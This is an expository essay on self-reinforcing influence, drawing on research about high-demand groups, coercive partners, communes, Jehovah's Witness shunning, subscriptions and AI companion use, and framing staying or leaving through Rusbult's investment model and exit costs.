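# Self-reinforcing influence: how groups, partners and AI companions keep people coming back

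## What self-reinforcing influence is and how it has been studied

Self-reinforcing influence is influence that makes further contact with the influencer more likely for reasons other than the contact being worthwhile. Janja Lalich, now a sociologist, has described a case from her own life. In the 1970s she joined the Democratic Workers Party, an American Marxist-Leninist group, and stayed for around ten years. She rose to a high rank, worked long hours and saw little of anyone outside the party. She had doubts, but she could not voice them and kept them at the back of her mind. She recalls that former members were harassed and attacked, and that she felt increasingly threatened herself. She still went back to work for the party, and left only when it dissolved.

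She may well have believed in the party for much of that time, but her account also gives reasons for staying that have nothing to do with the party's merits. Leaving looked dangerous. That danger is an exit cost, which is something a person loses or suffers because they leave. After years of long hours, she also had few alternatives, meaning whatever life without the influencer would offer, such as other people, income, housing, beliefs and sources of comfort.

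This suggests a test: whether the person would still return if they lost nothing by leaving and their alternatives were intact. Someone who has sung in the same choir for thirty years, and has other friends and other evenings out, would still go back out of ordinary loyalty. A man who opens the same news site every morning would probably return too, since nothing stops him leaving now, but he returns out of habit, which a change of routine will often end. One-off persuasion is excluded because it doesn't require repeated contact. A canvasser can change a voter's mind on the doorstep and never see the voter again. The test identifies people such as the group member who would leave tomorrow if she could keep her friends, or the wife who would have left years ago if she'd had her own bank account.

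The test has to count feelings that make leaving hard, such as fear, shame or the misery of the first weeks apart. Otherwise, a person who craves something but no longer enjoys it would count as merely loyal. Nearly every long relationship also becomes harder to leave over time, for example because of a shared mortgage, without anybody doing anything wrong. The answer is therefore a matter of degree, and it helps to ask how much of the difficulty the influencer created, whether or not anyone planned it.

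Researchers have most recently studied self-reinforcing influence in AI companions, meaning conversational AI systems that people use as friends, partners or confidants, whether or not they were sold for that purpose. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults before running an experiment. In the previous twelve months, 33% had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support. 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, the latter equivalent to around two million UK adults. Younger people and heavy users of AI were the most likely to do this. Of those who had, 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and only 5% used a product designed for companionship, so the user numbers of dedicated apps such as Replika leave out most of this use.

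### Three bodies of research

A high-demand group asks members to give it much of their time and money, obey it closely and give up many outside ties. Such groups are commonly called "cults", but many sociologists consider that word an insult and use "new religious movements" instead. Research on how these groups hold people goes back to studies of "thought reform", the political re-education programme in Communist China. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed people who had been through the programme and described eight recurring themes, including confession, a demand for purity and control of the whole social setting. The clinical psychologist Margaret Singer, in *The process of brainwashing*, applied these ideas to American groups, drawing on interviews and on court cases in which she gave evidence. Lalich later described "bounded choice", in which a group has so reshaped a member's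 view of events and values that even an extreme act feels free and consistent to them.

These writers studied what a group does to people and in what order. The British sociologist Eileen Barker instead wanted to know who joined and who left. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) recounts how she obtained a list of the Unification Church's entire British membership. The church was the movement of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, and the press called its followers Moonies. Barker drew interviewees from the list at random, talked to them usually for eight hours or more, and lived in the movement's centres for days or weeks at a time. She also gave questionnaires to members and to control groups. The religious-statistics archive BRIN lists her questionnaire data as covering 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend.

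Clinicians now tend to use the term "group psychological abuse". Tinelli, Destratis and colleagues (2026), in *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?*, define it as a systematic process in which leaders and other members repeatedly use abusive strategies to dominate people, restructure their identity and keep them dependent. It is unclear how many people experience it, because the last systematic estimate, of more than 2.5 million people in North America, is nearly twenty years old, and Tinelli and colleagues know of none for Europe.

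Coercive control is a continuing pattern of isolation, monitoring, intimidation and deprivation that one person uses to restrict another's freedom. The sociologist Evan Stark contributed most to the concept. *Towards a cognitive behavioural model of women survivors’ psychological experiences* (Choudhury and Luzón, 2025) summarises his 2007 account, in which coercion is the use of threats to get a particular response, and control is the deprivation, exploitation and standing commands that secure obedience indirectly. Stark called living under both a "condition of unfreedom". He argued against assessing abuse one assault at a time, because a single act can look minor to a professional who does not see the pattern around it.

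Researchers in this field measure how often a partner does particular things. One questionnaire, the Checklist of Controlling Behaviours, gives a score between 0 and 164. Researchers find participants through shelters, clinics, surveys and appeals for volunteers. Police also record offences in countries where coercive control is a crime. Forces in England and Wales recorded 43,774 in the year to March 2023, compared with 9,053 in 2018. Some of that rise is probably due to victims learning that the law exists, so it is a poor guide to whether the behaviour is becoming more common. When Choudhury and Luzón asked women what had kept them in the relationship, their answers included their finances and what they thought would happen if they left.

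In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when a firm, an organisation or a state they belong to gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty delays exit, which gives complaints a chance to work. A heavy penalty for leaving also keeps people in, but it removes their threat to leave, which is much of the reason to listen to their complaints. The book offers a theory rather than a survey, and the theory applies to anyone with a choice to make, from customers to church members. The psychologist Caryl Rusbult later included a similar weighing of reasons to stay or leave in her investment model of why couples stay together.

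Leaving a group can be hard even when nobody uses a special technique to prevent it. Religion Watch's *Steeper costs in exiting new religious movements for second-generation* (2016) describes interviews with former members who were born into these movements. Many had put off leaving because it meant breaking with their parents.

### The dispute over "brainwashing"

In November 1978 more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, most of them from cyanide. Critics had already been accusing new religions of brainwashing for some years. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reviewed how the public became much more receptive to this accusation after Jonestown, and to "deprogramming", in which people hired by a member's family kidnapped him and held him until he renounced the faith.

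Singer held that the process was not mysterious and that a group could carry it out with "just words and group pressures, put together in packaged forms", without a prison or violence. She named six conditions. The group keeps the recruit unaware that anyone is trying to change him, controls his time and surroundings, makes him feel powerless and dependent, suppresses his old behaviour, rewards new behaviour, and puts forward a closed system of logic that admits no criticism. Each step is small enough to miss. In one of her examples, a young man at a lecture saw shoes lined up along the wall and took off his own, heard soft voices and lowered his, and sat through the evening without asking the questions he wanted to ask. When his hosts invited him to another lecture, he declined, and two men hurried him out by a back door so that the others would not hear.

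The young man did not go back. Some groups defended themselves by pointing out that not everyone joins or stays. Singer replied that no such programme works on everybody, and that the better organised it is, the more people succumb. *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, by the anthropologist Galanti (1984), gives some support to Singer's description, though not to the word "brainwashing". Galanti attended a three-day Unification Church workshop in California under an assumed identity, expecting brainwashing techniques. Galanti saw none, but found the ordinary-looking socialising subtle and powerful, and was affected by it.

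Most sociologists of religion rejected the brainwashing theory. In *A critique of brainwashing claims*, Richardson argued that it rested on little evidence. Lifton had 40 subjects and described only 11 in detail, while the psychologist Edgar Schein, the other early authority, studied 15 American civilians who had returned from Chinese prisons. Both men's research suggested that the Chinese methods did little more than change outward behaviour temporarily. Those methods also relied on physical coercion, which the American groups mostly did not use. Many recruits had already been looking for a new religion, and psychological studies often found members better off, with less neurotic distress and less drug use. Richardson also argued that the theory was useful to parents, who could blame the group for their son or daughter's choice, and to former members, who could disown a decision they regretted.

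Richardson also argued that if the techniques were so powerful, the movements should have been enormous. The Family, formerly the Children of God, had taken in more than 57,000 people over 25 years but had only about 3,000 adult members when he wrote.

Barker's figures on joining and leaving are the best evidence on this side. She followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential Unification Church workshop in the London area during 1979. Barker reports that 90% did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. According to a review in The Spectator (1984) of her book on the research, 10% of attendees joined for more than a week and 4% were still full-time members two years later, though other summaries of the book put the first figure at 8%. The American psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 potential converts in a similar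 US study at around the same time, and Barker calls his results "remarkably similar" to hers. At her rates, about ten people in his group would have joined and about four would still have been members after two years.

Whether 4% is small depends on the comparison. The participants had already agreed to give up some days to a religious workshop, and a full-time commitment is a lot to get from one in 25 of them. But Barker concluded that the techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible", and that is hard to dispute on these numbers.

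Even with high turnover, some members may have been held in the group. Of the 40 in every 1,000 who remained, all may have been content, or 30 may have been content while ten wanted to go and felt unable to. The joining and leaving rates would be the same in either case. High turnover can even help produce a tightly held core because, as Tinelli and colleagues note, people who express doubts tend to leave early. The remaining members are then more alike, and anyone who begins to doubt later has fewer people to share those doubts with.

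The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki defended the concept of brainwashing as a way to explain why members stay in a group. In *The Blacklisting of a Concept*, he complained that his colleagues had mistaken it for a theory of recruitment, when it properly referred to the manipulation of exit costs among veteran members. His *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998) presents brainwashing as only one of the factors that can make a religious community hard to leave. Dick Anthony, his most persistent critic, accused him of implying that members lose their free will. Zablocki (2005) denied this, arguing that a cost can constrain a choice without eliminating it.

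Zablocki also rejected turnover as evidence against his theory, because many organisations lose members quickly and still have a stable, highly committed core. Exit costs belong to individuals, so researchers have to measure them person by person. For financial costs, he suggested finding how large a bribe would get the person to leave. For emotional ones, researchers would have to rely on a questionnaire, much as psychologists do to measure self-esteem. To test the theory, they would then check whether a member's exit cost is significantly higher after the group's programme of persuasion than before it.

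That claim can be tested, and Barker's numbers don't bear on it. It is also much narrower than the claim that deprogrammers used to justify kidnapping. But it was mostly a proposal. The 2005 article sets aside the question of how common brainwashing is, and Zablocki conceded that his explanations of why it would work were conjecture. The sociologists have the stronger argument on recruitment. But rates of joining and leaving are nearly useless for studying what happens to people who have been inside for years. For that, "exit cost" is a more helpful term than "brainwashing" because it refers to something measurable.

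### Who ends up in the samples

Researchers disagree partly because they interviewed different people. According to Barker, supporters of the brainwashing thesis had rarely studied current members. They relied on former members, especially deprogrammed ones, who condemn their old groups much more strongly than people who left by themselves. Former members' accounts also grow more selective over time. Barker's own interviewees were on the membership list, so they probably didn't include people who had joined and quickly left. Her strongest criticism of the field, including her own side, was that few studies had a control group.

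Research on abusive partners has a similar problem. Choudhury and Luzón used the social media platform X to find 14 women who identified themselves as having experienced coercive control. For safety, the study excluded anyone still living with her abuser. Studies based in shelters include only women who managed to reach one.

Former members and shelter residents are not a random sample of the people exposed to the influence. Such samples tend to omit people who drifted away early and unharmed, which makes the influence look stronger than it is. They also omit people who never got out, which makes it look weaker, and nobody knows which error is larger.

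Researchers can avoid part of the problem when they study AI companions. They can't randomly assign people to a commune or a violent husband, but Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned their 2,028 adults to warmer or colder versions of the same AI model, so the people who got the warm version had not chosen it. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. That is much shorter than Lalich's ten years, though, and they came back each day because the experiment required it.

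## The decision to stay or leave, and how contact changes it

Zablocki wanted researchers to measure exit costs person by person. They would also need to know what else each person is weighing, since a high exit cost hardly matters to someone who doesn't want to leave. The investment model, which Caryl Rusbult developed for her doctorate in the late 1970s, covers both. Rusbult, Agnew and Arriaga (2011), in *The Investment Model of Commitment Processes*, trace it to a long drive in 1976, when a friend asked Rusbult why people stick with their partners. She talked across two states about what attracts people to each other, but that didn't answer the question, so the friend asked it again.

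### The investment model

The model predicts commitment, by which Rusbult meant an intention to stay together with a feeling of attachment. Rusbult (1983), in *A Longitudinal Test of the Investment Model*, wrote it as a sum:

commitment = satisfaction − alternatives + investments

Satisfaction is the rewards of the relationship, minus its drawbacks, minus what the person expects from relationships in general. Someone with low expectations can therefore be satisfied with a relationship that offers few rewards. The alternative that counts is the best option outside the relationship, which might be another partner, living alone, or more time with friends and relatives. Investments are whatever the person has put into the relationship or attached to it and would lose if it ended. They include time, effort and confidences, as well as things that began outside the relationship, such as a home or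 a circle of friends. Later research added the couple's future plans, which may explain how two people who met recently can already be strongly committed.

On this account, a person can be unhappy and still committed if the alternatives are poor enough or the investments large enough.

Researchers can't ethically vary these factors in real couples, so Rusbult (1980), in *Commitment and Satisfaction in Romantic Associations*, asked 171 students to imagine themselves in a story. In the women's version, Sarah's boyfriend has moved away and she meets someone new. Rusbult varied the boyfriend's distance, the new man's appeal, and how much Sarah had invested in the relationship. She had been with her boyfriend for a month, a year, or a year while also working for his father, in a job she would feel she had to quit if they broke up. With the boyfriend 1,000 miles away and an appealing rival, average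 commitment on a scale from 3 to 27 was 15.1 for the smallest investment, 16.4 for the middle one and 17.4 for the largest. Commitment was also higher when the rival was less appealing, but distance made no significant difference. The shifts are modest, and the students were guessing how they would feel in the character's place.

Rusbult then followed 34 students in real relationships for seven months, sending them a questionnaire every 17 days. Their average investment score rose from 5.9 to 8.1 on a nine-point scale, although only the 20 people still in their relationships answered the last questionnaire. Satisfaction rose slightly. Alternatives looked worse over time, which surprised Rusbult because the model doesn't require it. She suggested that possible partners stop approaching someone who is taken, or that the person comes to find them less appealing. These changes appeared in ordinary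 student relationships, where nobody was trying to trap anyone.

Four of the students had partners who left them. Their satisfaction had grown less than that of students whose relationships lasted, but they kept investing just as heavily while their alternatives got worse. Rusbult called this "entrapment", though four people are too few to establish a pattern. The five who ended their own relationships had been withdrawing their investments beforehand, and their alternatives had improved.

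### How well the model predicts

Le and Agnew (2003), in *Commitment and its theorized determinants*, pooled 52 studies, with 60 independent samples and 11,582 participants. Commitment correlated at .68 with satisfaction, −.48 with alternatives and .46 with investments. With all three in one regression, the standardised coefficients were .510, −.217 and .240, so satisfaction predicted commitment about twice as strongly as either of the others. Together they accounted for 61% of the variation in commitment. Tran, Judge and Kashima (2019), in *Commitment in relationships*, pooled 202 samples with 50,427 participants and found similar correlations of .65 for satisfaction, −.43 for alternatives and .53 for investments.

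The model is less accurate at predicting what people do. Across 12 studies with 1,720 participants, Le and Agnew found a correlation of .47 between commitment and whether the person later stayed, so commitment accounted for about 22% of the variation in who stayed.

The model matters most for people who stay in relationships that are plainly bad for them. Many people used to explain this as something wrong with the victim. Rusbult and Martz (1995), in *Remaining in an Abusive Relationship*, analysed intake interviews at a shelter for battered women. Commitment was stronger among women who had poor economic alternatives, had invested heavily (by marrying, for example), and reported less severe abuse. Women who returned to their partners immediately after leaving the shelter had been more committed than those who did not. According to Rusbult and colleagues, alternatives and investments were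 strongly related to both commitment and going back, but satisfaction was related only weakly or not at all, depending on the measure.

Rhatigan and Axsom (2006), in *Using the Investment Model to Understand Battered Women's Commitment to Abusive Relationships*, repeated the test with 51 women who were using services for battered women. All three factors again contributed, but this time satisfaction contributed most. It is therefore unclear how much women stay because they have nowhere better to go and how much because they still value something in the relationship. The usual questionnaires may not separate these reasons well, because commitment scores overlap heavily with satisfaction scores. *Running on empty* reports a separate scale for "nonvoluntary dependence", which correlated with commitment, investments and alternatives but not with satisfaction.

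Most of this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish the direction of cause. Poor alternatives may make people committed, but committed people also talk down their alternatives and may count their past sacrifices as investments. Xu, Zhao and colleagues note in *Revisit the causal inference between organizational commitment and job satisfaction* that workplace studies differ widely on whether satisfaction or commitment comes first.

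The questions can also overlap. Rusbult's 1983 questionnaire measured alternatives partly by asking how they compared with the current relationship, and commitment partly by asking how attractive an alternative would have to be before the person left. People who answer both questions consistently will produce a correlation between the two measures, regardless of whether one causes the other. Researchers had no published questionnaire in common until Rusbult, Martz and Agnew (1998) produced one, so most of the studies that Le and Agnew pooled had used their own.

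Following people over time at least establishes the order of events. *College Women's Stay/Leave Decisions in Abusive Dating Relationships* describes a survey of 323 women at the start and end of a ten-week term. Its model predicted which of the abused women would leave, but it included childhood abuse, distress, self-esteem and a tendency to avoid problems as well as Rusbult's three terms, so the result does not show how well those three terms predict leaving on their own.

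Experiments can show cause, but only in situations somewhat removed from real relationships. In two experiments, Christopher Agnew and his colleagues varied how they described the American "war on terror" to participants. Support for continuing it was highest when the descriptions presented good results, poor alternatives and large investments, including casualties. This is decent evidence that all three factors can affect commitment to a policy, but weaker evidence about marriages.

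### A rule for staying and leaving

A cruder version of the model makes it easier to follow one person over time. Let S be satisfaction, C the exit cost and A the alternatives, all measured by what they are worth to that person. The person stays while

S + C > A

C includes Rusbult's investments and also penalties unrelated to what the person put in, such as a threat of violence. The coefficients from the meta-analyses can't be used in the rule because they describe questionnaire scores, and nobody has measured S, C and A on a common scale. The rule can show what follows from a change in one of them, but it can't predict when somebody will leave.

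Influence reinforces itself when contact raises C or lowers A. If contact only raises S, the person comes back because doing so is worthwhile.

The following example uses invented numbers. A woman joins a group with S at 6, C at 0 and A at 5. Each month she enjoys it a little less, so S falls by 0.3. C rises by 0.2, perhaps because more of her friends are members, and A falls by 0.3 as she loses touch with people outside the group.

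| Month | S | C | A | Margin for staying (S + C − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Over ten months, her satisfaction (S) halves, but her margin for staying triples. If C and A had not changed, she would have left in month four, when S reached 4.8 and A was still 5. If only C had changed, she would have stayed until month ten. If only A had changed, her margin would have stayed at 1, because A fell exactly as fast as S.

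Suppose that in month ten someone offers to cover her whole exit cost. C is now 0, but S is 3 and A is 2, so she still stays. She would leave only if her alternatives had also recovered to more than 3, which is why the test for self-reinforcing influence has to remove the exit cost and restore the alternatives together. The example also shows a problem with Zablocki's idea of measuring exit cost by the bribe needed to get someone to leave. Before the offer, the bribe would have to cover her whole margin of 3, although her exit cost is only 2. A perfectly happy member with no exit cost might need a larger bribe.

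Suppose that her family removes her by force. She has already suffered the losses of leaving, but the group is still worth 3 to her and her alternatives outside it are worth 2, so she goes back. If her alternatives recover at the rate they declined, they will overtake the group in the fourth month. If going back would also restore what she lost by leaving, such as her friends in the group, the group would be worth 5 to her, and her alternatives would need more than ten months to overtake it.

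Women who have left violent partners describe something similar. Mabunda, Mokgatle and Madiba (2025), in *Turning Points as a Catalyst for Escaping Partner Violence*, interviewed 11 women in shelters in Gauteng, South Africa. Some had gone back many times, citing their partner's apologies but also having no permanent place to stay and being unwelcome at their parents' home. One woman's mother complained about money and kept asking when she was going back to her partner. Another woman's partner threw her out during a strict Covid lockdown, when she needed a permit to be on the street, and she had to return and ask him for somewhere to sleep. She described no remorse on his part, so satisfaction with the relationship seems unlikely to explain her return.

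An AI companion seems to start with C close to zero, since anyone can delete an app. The rule therefore predicts that people will stop using it as soon as they stop enjoying it, unless continued use raises C or lowers A. *Bonding with AI* reports that, among 8,631 users over three months, those who interacted more with an AI expressed more commitment, though at a diminishing rate. Users who expressed more intimacy in their first interaction were also more likely to continue, so some of the difference between users existed from the start.

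Some users make investments much like those people make in human relationships. The website Sex and Psychology describes a survey of 29 people who used Replika, a companion app, in its romantic mode. PsyPost's *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children* includes users' accounts of role-played marriages and a role-played pregnancy. Many traced their commitment to needs that people had not met. One woman said her Replika made her feel valuable and wanted, unlike her former partners. Her alternatives may have been poor before she opened the app, rather than because of it.

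The best test would follow users over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) did this and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being, which fits a falling A. Its results on continued use fit the model less well. Each step up in how intensively people used chatbots went with roughly double the odds that they were still using them at the follow-up. Neither how much they confided in the chatbot nor using it for companionship made a significant difference. Rusbult lists confidences as an example of an investment, so under the model, people who confided more should have been more likely to stay. The analysis held intensity constant, so it could have missed an effect if confiding works by making people use the chatbot more. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that everything a user tells a chatbot makes them more likely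 to keep using it.

### Where the rule breaks down

The A in the rule is the alternative as the person sees it. A man who believes that his family will never speak to him again has a low A even if they are waiting for him to call, and one phone call could raise it. But outsiders don't necessarily judge the situation better than the person in it. *Conceptualising the separation from an abusive partner* (Di Basilio, Guglielmucci and Livanou, 2022) reviews research on how well victims of abuse assess their danger. Some studies found them very accurate, because they notice when the violence escalates or the partner's behaviour changes. Others found that optimism or distress clouded their judgement.

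The values also change from hour to hour. One of the women in Gauteng said she was "always in two minds" about going. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that S and C add up to 4, and that life alone seems worth 5 on a calm afternoon but 2 in the middle of the night. She will leave in the afternoon and want to go back that night. A single bad hour is enough to send her back, so she has to get through all of them to stay away. This could matter a good deal for AI companions, which are available at any hour. It is also why people use commitment devices, which are arrangements made in advance that make a later change of mind harder to act on.

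Fear is harder to fit into the rule. We can treat it as a very large C, and the arithmetic still works, but it is then misleading to say that the person chooses to stay. The Institute for Family Studies' *Eight Reasons Women Stay in Abusive Relationships* describes a woman whose husband threatened to hunt her down, harm her children in front of her and then kill her. Such threats can be realistic. Fleury, Sullivan and Bybee (2000), in *When Ending the Relationship Doesn't End the Violence*, interviewed women over the two years after they left a shelter, and a former partner assaulted more than a third of them in that time. Fear can also make people leave. Di Basilio and colleagues note that escalating violence sometimes prompts a woman to leave and sometimes delays her, because she is afraid of how her partner will react. The same assault lowers S and raises C, and we can't tell from the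 rule alone which change will be larger.

The rule also doesn't cover whether a person feels able to leave. In *Decision-Making and Abuse, What Relationship in Victims of Violence?*, Lausi, Burrai and colleagues (2023) describe a study by Choice and Lamke that divided the decision into two questions, "Will I be better off?" and "Can I do it?". Satisfaction, alternatives, investments and other people's views on what she should do all bear on the first question. Choice and Lamke did not manage to measure whether she felt able to leave, so they couldn't test how much that mattered.

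### Leaving as a process

According to the rule, a person leaves as soon as A exceeds S + C, but many people take much longer and leave more than once. Some researchers describe this with the "stages of change" model, which psychologists also apply to other changes in behaviour. A person starts with no intention of changing (precontemplation), begins to consider it (contemplation), prepares, acts, and then has to keep the change up (maintenance). Other researchers emphasise turning points, events that change how a woman sees her partner or her situation, such as an attack that makes her think he will kill her. Others combine the two approaches.

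Mabunda and colleagues found evidence of both. One woman improved her alternatives before she left by buying a bed, a kitchen unit and other second-hand furniture, much as the students who left in Rusbult's study had withdrawn their investments. Another woman's alternatives had not improved, but staying had become so bad that she decided to leave that same day without knowing where she would go. She thought that sleeping under a bridge would be better than staying.

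The case of the woman with the furniture is hard to explain with the rule as it stands, because the rule compares people's current options and leaves out what they do to change them. Her case is also hard to explain with "learned helplessness", an older theory that people stop trying when they have found that nothing they do makes a difference. Critics of that theory point out that victims often plan their escape and make several attempts.

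Di Basilio and colleagues interviewed 12 women who had left abusive partners and 18 support workers, and concluded that leaving does not follow a fixed sequence. They distinguish "promoters", which move a woman towards leaving over time, from "accelerators", which affect the decision more strongly and directly. The women saw themselves as having actively ended the abuse, while the workers thought that the authorities and support services had mostly led the process. The researchers found the women through a charity that provides such services, so they probably missed women who left without professional help, who might have given the services even less credit.

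Going back can also make it harder to leave the next time. Di Basilio and colleagues cite research suggesting that friends and relatives gradually give less support to a woman who has left several times, and that some withdraw because they fear her partner. She may then have fewer people to turn to when she tries again.

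## Raising the cost of leaving

A group or a partner can directly make it harder to leave by ensuring that anyone who does has to give something up. Much of the statistical evidence on this comes from American communes, many of which held property in common.

### Communes that lasted

In *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared 30 American communes from the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Nine lasted at least 25 years, which she counted as success. She described six processes that bind members to a group. Two of them, sacrifice (such as going without alcohol or sex) and investment (such as handing over property), give people a reason to stay. The other four are renouncing outside ties, communion with fellow members, mortification (such as confession) and surrender to the group's authority. The nine successful communes generally made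 more use of these practices than the other 21.

Critics have found many problems with the comparison. *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) summarises the objections of one critic, Andelson. Kanter counted practices without establishing how strong each one was. She also recorded a commune as celibate if it had been celibate at any point in its history. A commune that survives for a century has more time to take up celibacy than one that collapses in its third year, so survival could lead to the practices as well as result from them.

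In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) used a larger sample. They used records from 83 nineteenth-century American communes to compare the constraints and rituals each imposed on members with how long it survived. According to Rubin and colleagues, the requirements that went with the longest survival were hard for a half-hearted member to fake, such as wearing a uniform, giving up alcohol, surrendering possessions or limiting contact with outsiders. Sosis wrote in 2004 that the relationship held among the religious communes but not among the secular ones. This difference is hard to explain by exit costs alone, because a secular member who had given up his property had as much to lose by leaving as a religious one.

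Religion may matter less today. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, analysed 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival after accounting for other factors. A commune's population, its age and whether it owned its land did affect survival. Owning land might discourage members from leaving if they can't take a share of it with them, but it also means no landlord can evict the commune.

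A commune's survival is a poor measure of whether its members were free to leave. A commune can last 50 years by replacing everyone who leaves, and the 25-year test doesn't distinguish a contented community from a miserable one. Rubin and colleagues tried to measure contentment instead by surveying 215 existing communities, and found that the way a community made decisions mattered more than anything else they tested. But they usually had only one respondent per community, and that person was probably not an unhappy member who felt unable to leave.

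### Screening or trapping

In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone explained the success of demanding groups without assuming coercion. He treated a religion as a club whose members benefit from each other's enthusiasm. Singing is better when everybody sings, and a mutual aid fund works only if people pay into it. Such a club attracts free riders, who enjoy what the others provide and contribute little. The club can't easily measure effort, but it can require everyone to wear odd clothes or give up dancing. This keeps away people who are only mildly interested, and the rest get a better club. Iannaccone wrote that "strange as it may seem, many members come out ahead" (quoted in *Strict vs. Lax Churches*, Everyday Sociology Blog, 2008).

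In the rule S + C > A, screening raises satisfaction (S) for those who join, while trapping raises the exit cost (C). Either would make a commune last.

Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013), in *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*, tested screening in a laboratory, where nobody shared a doctrine or knew who else was in their group. In the basic game, four players get ten tokens each. Each token a player keeps earns that player 1 point, and each token put in the common pot earns all four players 0.4 points each. Each player ends with 10 points if everyone keeps all their tokens and 16 if everyone contributes them all. But a player who keeps all ten while the other three contribute all of theirs ends with 22, so players are strongly tempted to free-ride.

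In the second version, players chose how much to devalue the tokens they kept, to between 0.95 and 0.55 points each. The experimenters grouped people who had made similar choices and applied the group's average to all its members. The lost points vanish, so the sacrifice benefits nobody directly. In the harshest group, a lone free rider ends with 17.5 points instead of 22, while each member still gets 16 if everyone cooperates fully, so the gain from cheating falls from 6 points to 1.5. Joining a generous group to exploit it also becomes less attractive. A free rider who moves from the mildest group to the harshest loses 4 points on the kept tokens, and comes out ahead only if the other members each give at least 3.4 tokens more than those in the mildest group.

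People who chose harsher groups did contribute more to the pot. They could expect to gain on average, but ran a greater risk of ending up worse off than people in the lenient groups. Each game lasted one round and nothing carried over, so no one could have stayed for fear of losing an investment. Screening can therefore work without trapping. The experiment doesn't show that screening explains the communes, where both could have been happening at once. Part of the effect also comes from making private pursuits worth less to existing members, which is separate from screening and counts in the rule as a fall in alternatives (A).

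One way to distinguish screening from barriers to leaving is to ask whether people who leave can get back what they gave up. A man who gave up whisky for his commune can drink again once he leaves. The ban made membership harder and leaving more attractive, so if communes with such bans last longer, the likelier reason is that the bans screened out less committed people. If he also gave the commune his farm, he doesn't get it back. That gift may have shown that he was serious when he joined, but it also leaves him with nowhere to go. Sosis and Bressler's list of requirements includes both kinds of sacrifice, along with limits on outside contact, which reduce a member's alternatives. Counting the requirements can't show which of these mattered.

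A better test is to change what people already inside would lose by leaving, because they have all passed whatever screening there was. The economist Ran Abramitzky came close to this in *The Limits of Equality* (2008), a study of Israeli kibbutzim. Members of a traditional kibbutz owned its property jointly and could not take their share with them if they left. Abramitzky argued that this helped kibbutzim keep their most capable members, who had the most to gain by leaving a place that shared income equally. In the 1980s a financial crisis hit some kibbutzim much harder than others. Those left with less wealth later moved further away from equal sharing, as we would expect if they had less shared wealth to keep their best earners and had to pay them more instead.

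Aimone and colleagues list his research among the applications of the sacrifice theory, but this result supports trapping better than screening, since the crisis changed what members stood to lose long after they had joined. It isn't a clean test, because a rich kibbutz also had better houses and a better dining hall, so its wealth raised satisfaction as well as the exit cost. Separating the two effects would require letting members take their share with them and counting how many left.

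Screening also depends on people choosing to join with some idea of what the group will demand of them, so it can't explain why someone stays in a group their parents chose.

### Shunning

Jehovah's Witnesses are a Christian denomination with more than eight million members. Elders can expel, or "disfellowship", a baptised member who breaks its moral rules. Other Witnesses then shun that person, as they do anyone who formally resigns. Some people try to avoid this by "fading", or quietly ceasing to attend, but former members report that Witnesses now shun people who fade as well.

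Ransom, Monk and Heim (2021), in *Grieving the Living*, interviewed six British former Jehovah's Witnesses whose friends and relatives in the faith were shunning them. One, called John in the study, gradually withdrew from the faith along with his mother and brother, and lost contact with his sister, father, grandparents, aunts, uncles and cousins. Elders expelled Sue at 25, days after her wedding, because they did not recognise her husband's divorce. She compared the shunning to losing everybody she knew in a jumbo jet crash over the Atlantic, except that they were all still alive. Jo left in 1993 and saw her son's family normally for 18 years. In 2011 they did not turn up for a dinner she had cooked, and by the time of the interview she had not seen her son for six years.

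Unlike someone who loses a farm to a commune, a shunned person can undo the loss, but only by going back. Four of the six had sought readmission or planned to. Elders first expelled Claire when she was 15. She said that all her friends were Witnesses and so "the only way back is to go back". That meant sitting at the back of the hall while everybody ignored her. She was readmitted, expelled again at 30 after fleeing an abusive marriage, and readmitted a second time. Sophie tried five times to return and failed.

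Belief could also draw the women back. Sue said that she still believed the doctrine completely when the elders expelled her, and Joanne feared that she would die at Armageddon, so either might have gone back even if her family had kept speaking to her. Two of the women left for good after being readmitted, once they had stopped believing, although Sue also thought that the elders were about to expel her again. Getting their relatives back was evidently not enough to keep them in a religion they no longer believed in. Joanne had intended to return, but the shunning turned her against the religion, and by the time of the interview she hated it.

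The accounts of these six people show the harm shunning can do, but not how often it keeps people in. All six had left, and the interviewer, a former Witness, found four of them through Facebook forums. Ransom and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 35,000 Americans in which 66% of those raised as Witnesses no longer identified as Witnesses, one of the lowest retention rates of any religious tradition. A heavy penalty clearly doesn't stop most people from leaving. But like Barker's figures, the survey doesn't show why the rest stayed, and some may have stayed because they saw a sister or a son shunned.

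### Subscriptions

Even a small obstacle to leaving can keep people paying. *Selling Subscriptions* (Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney, 2023) studied ten popular subscription services using records from a large payment card network. Most subscriptions renew automatically, so a customer who does nothing stays. But when a bank replaces the customer's card, the service can't charge the old one, and the customer has to decide whether to enter the new number. Many more customers dropped out at that point than in an ordinary month, which suggests that some had not been staying because they wanted the service. The paper estimated that inattention raised sellers' revenue by 14% to more than 200%, depending on the service.

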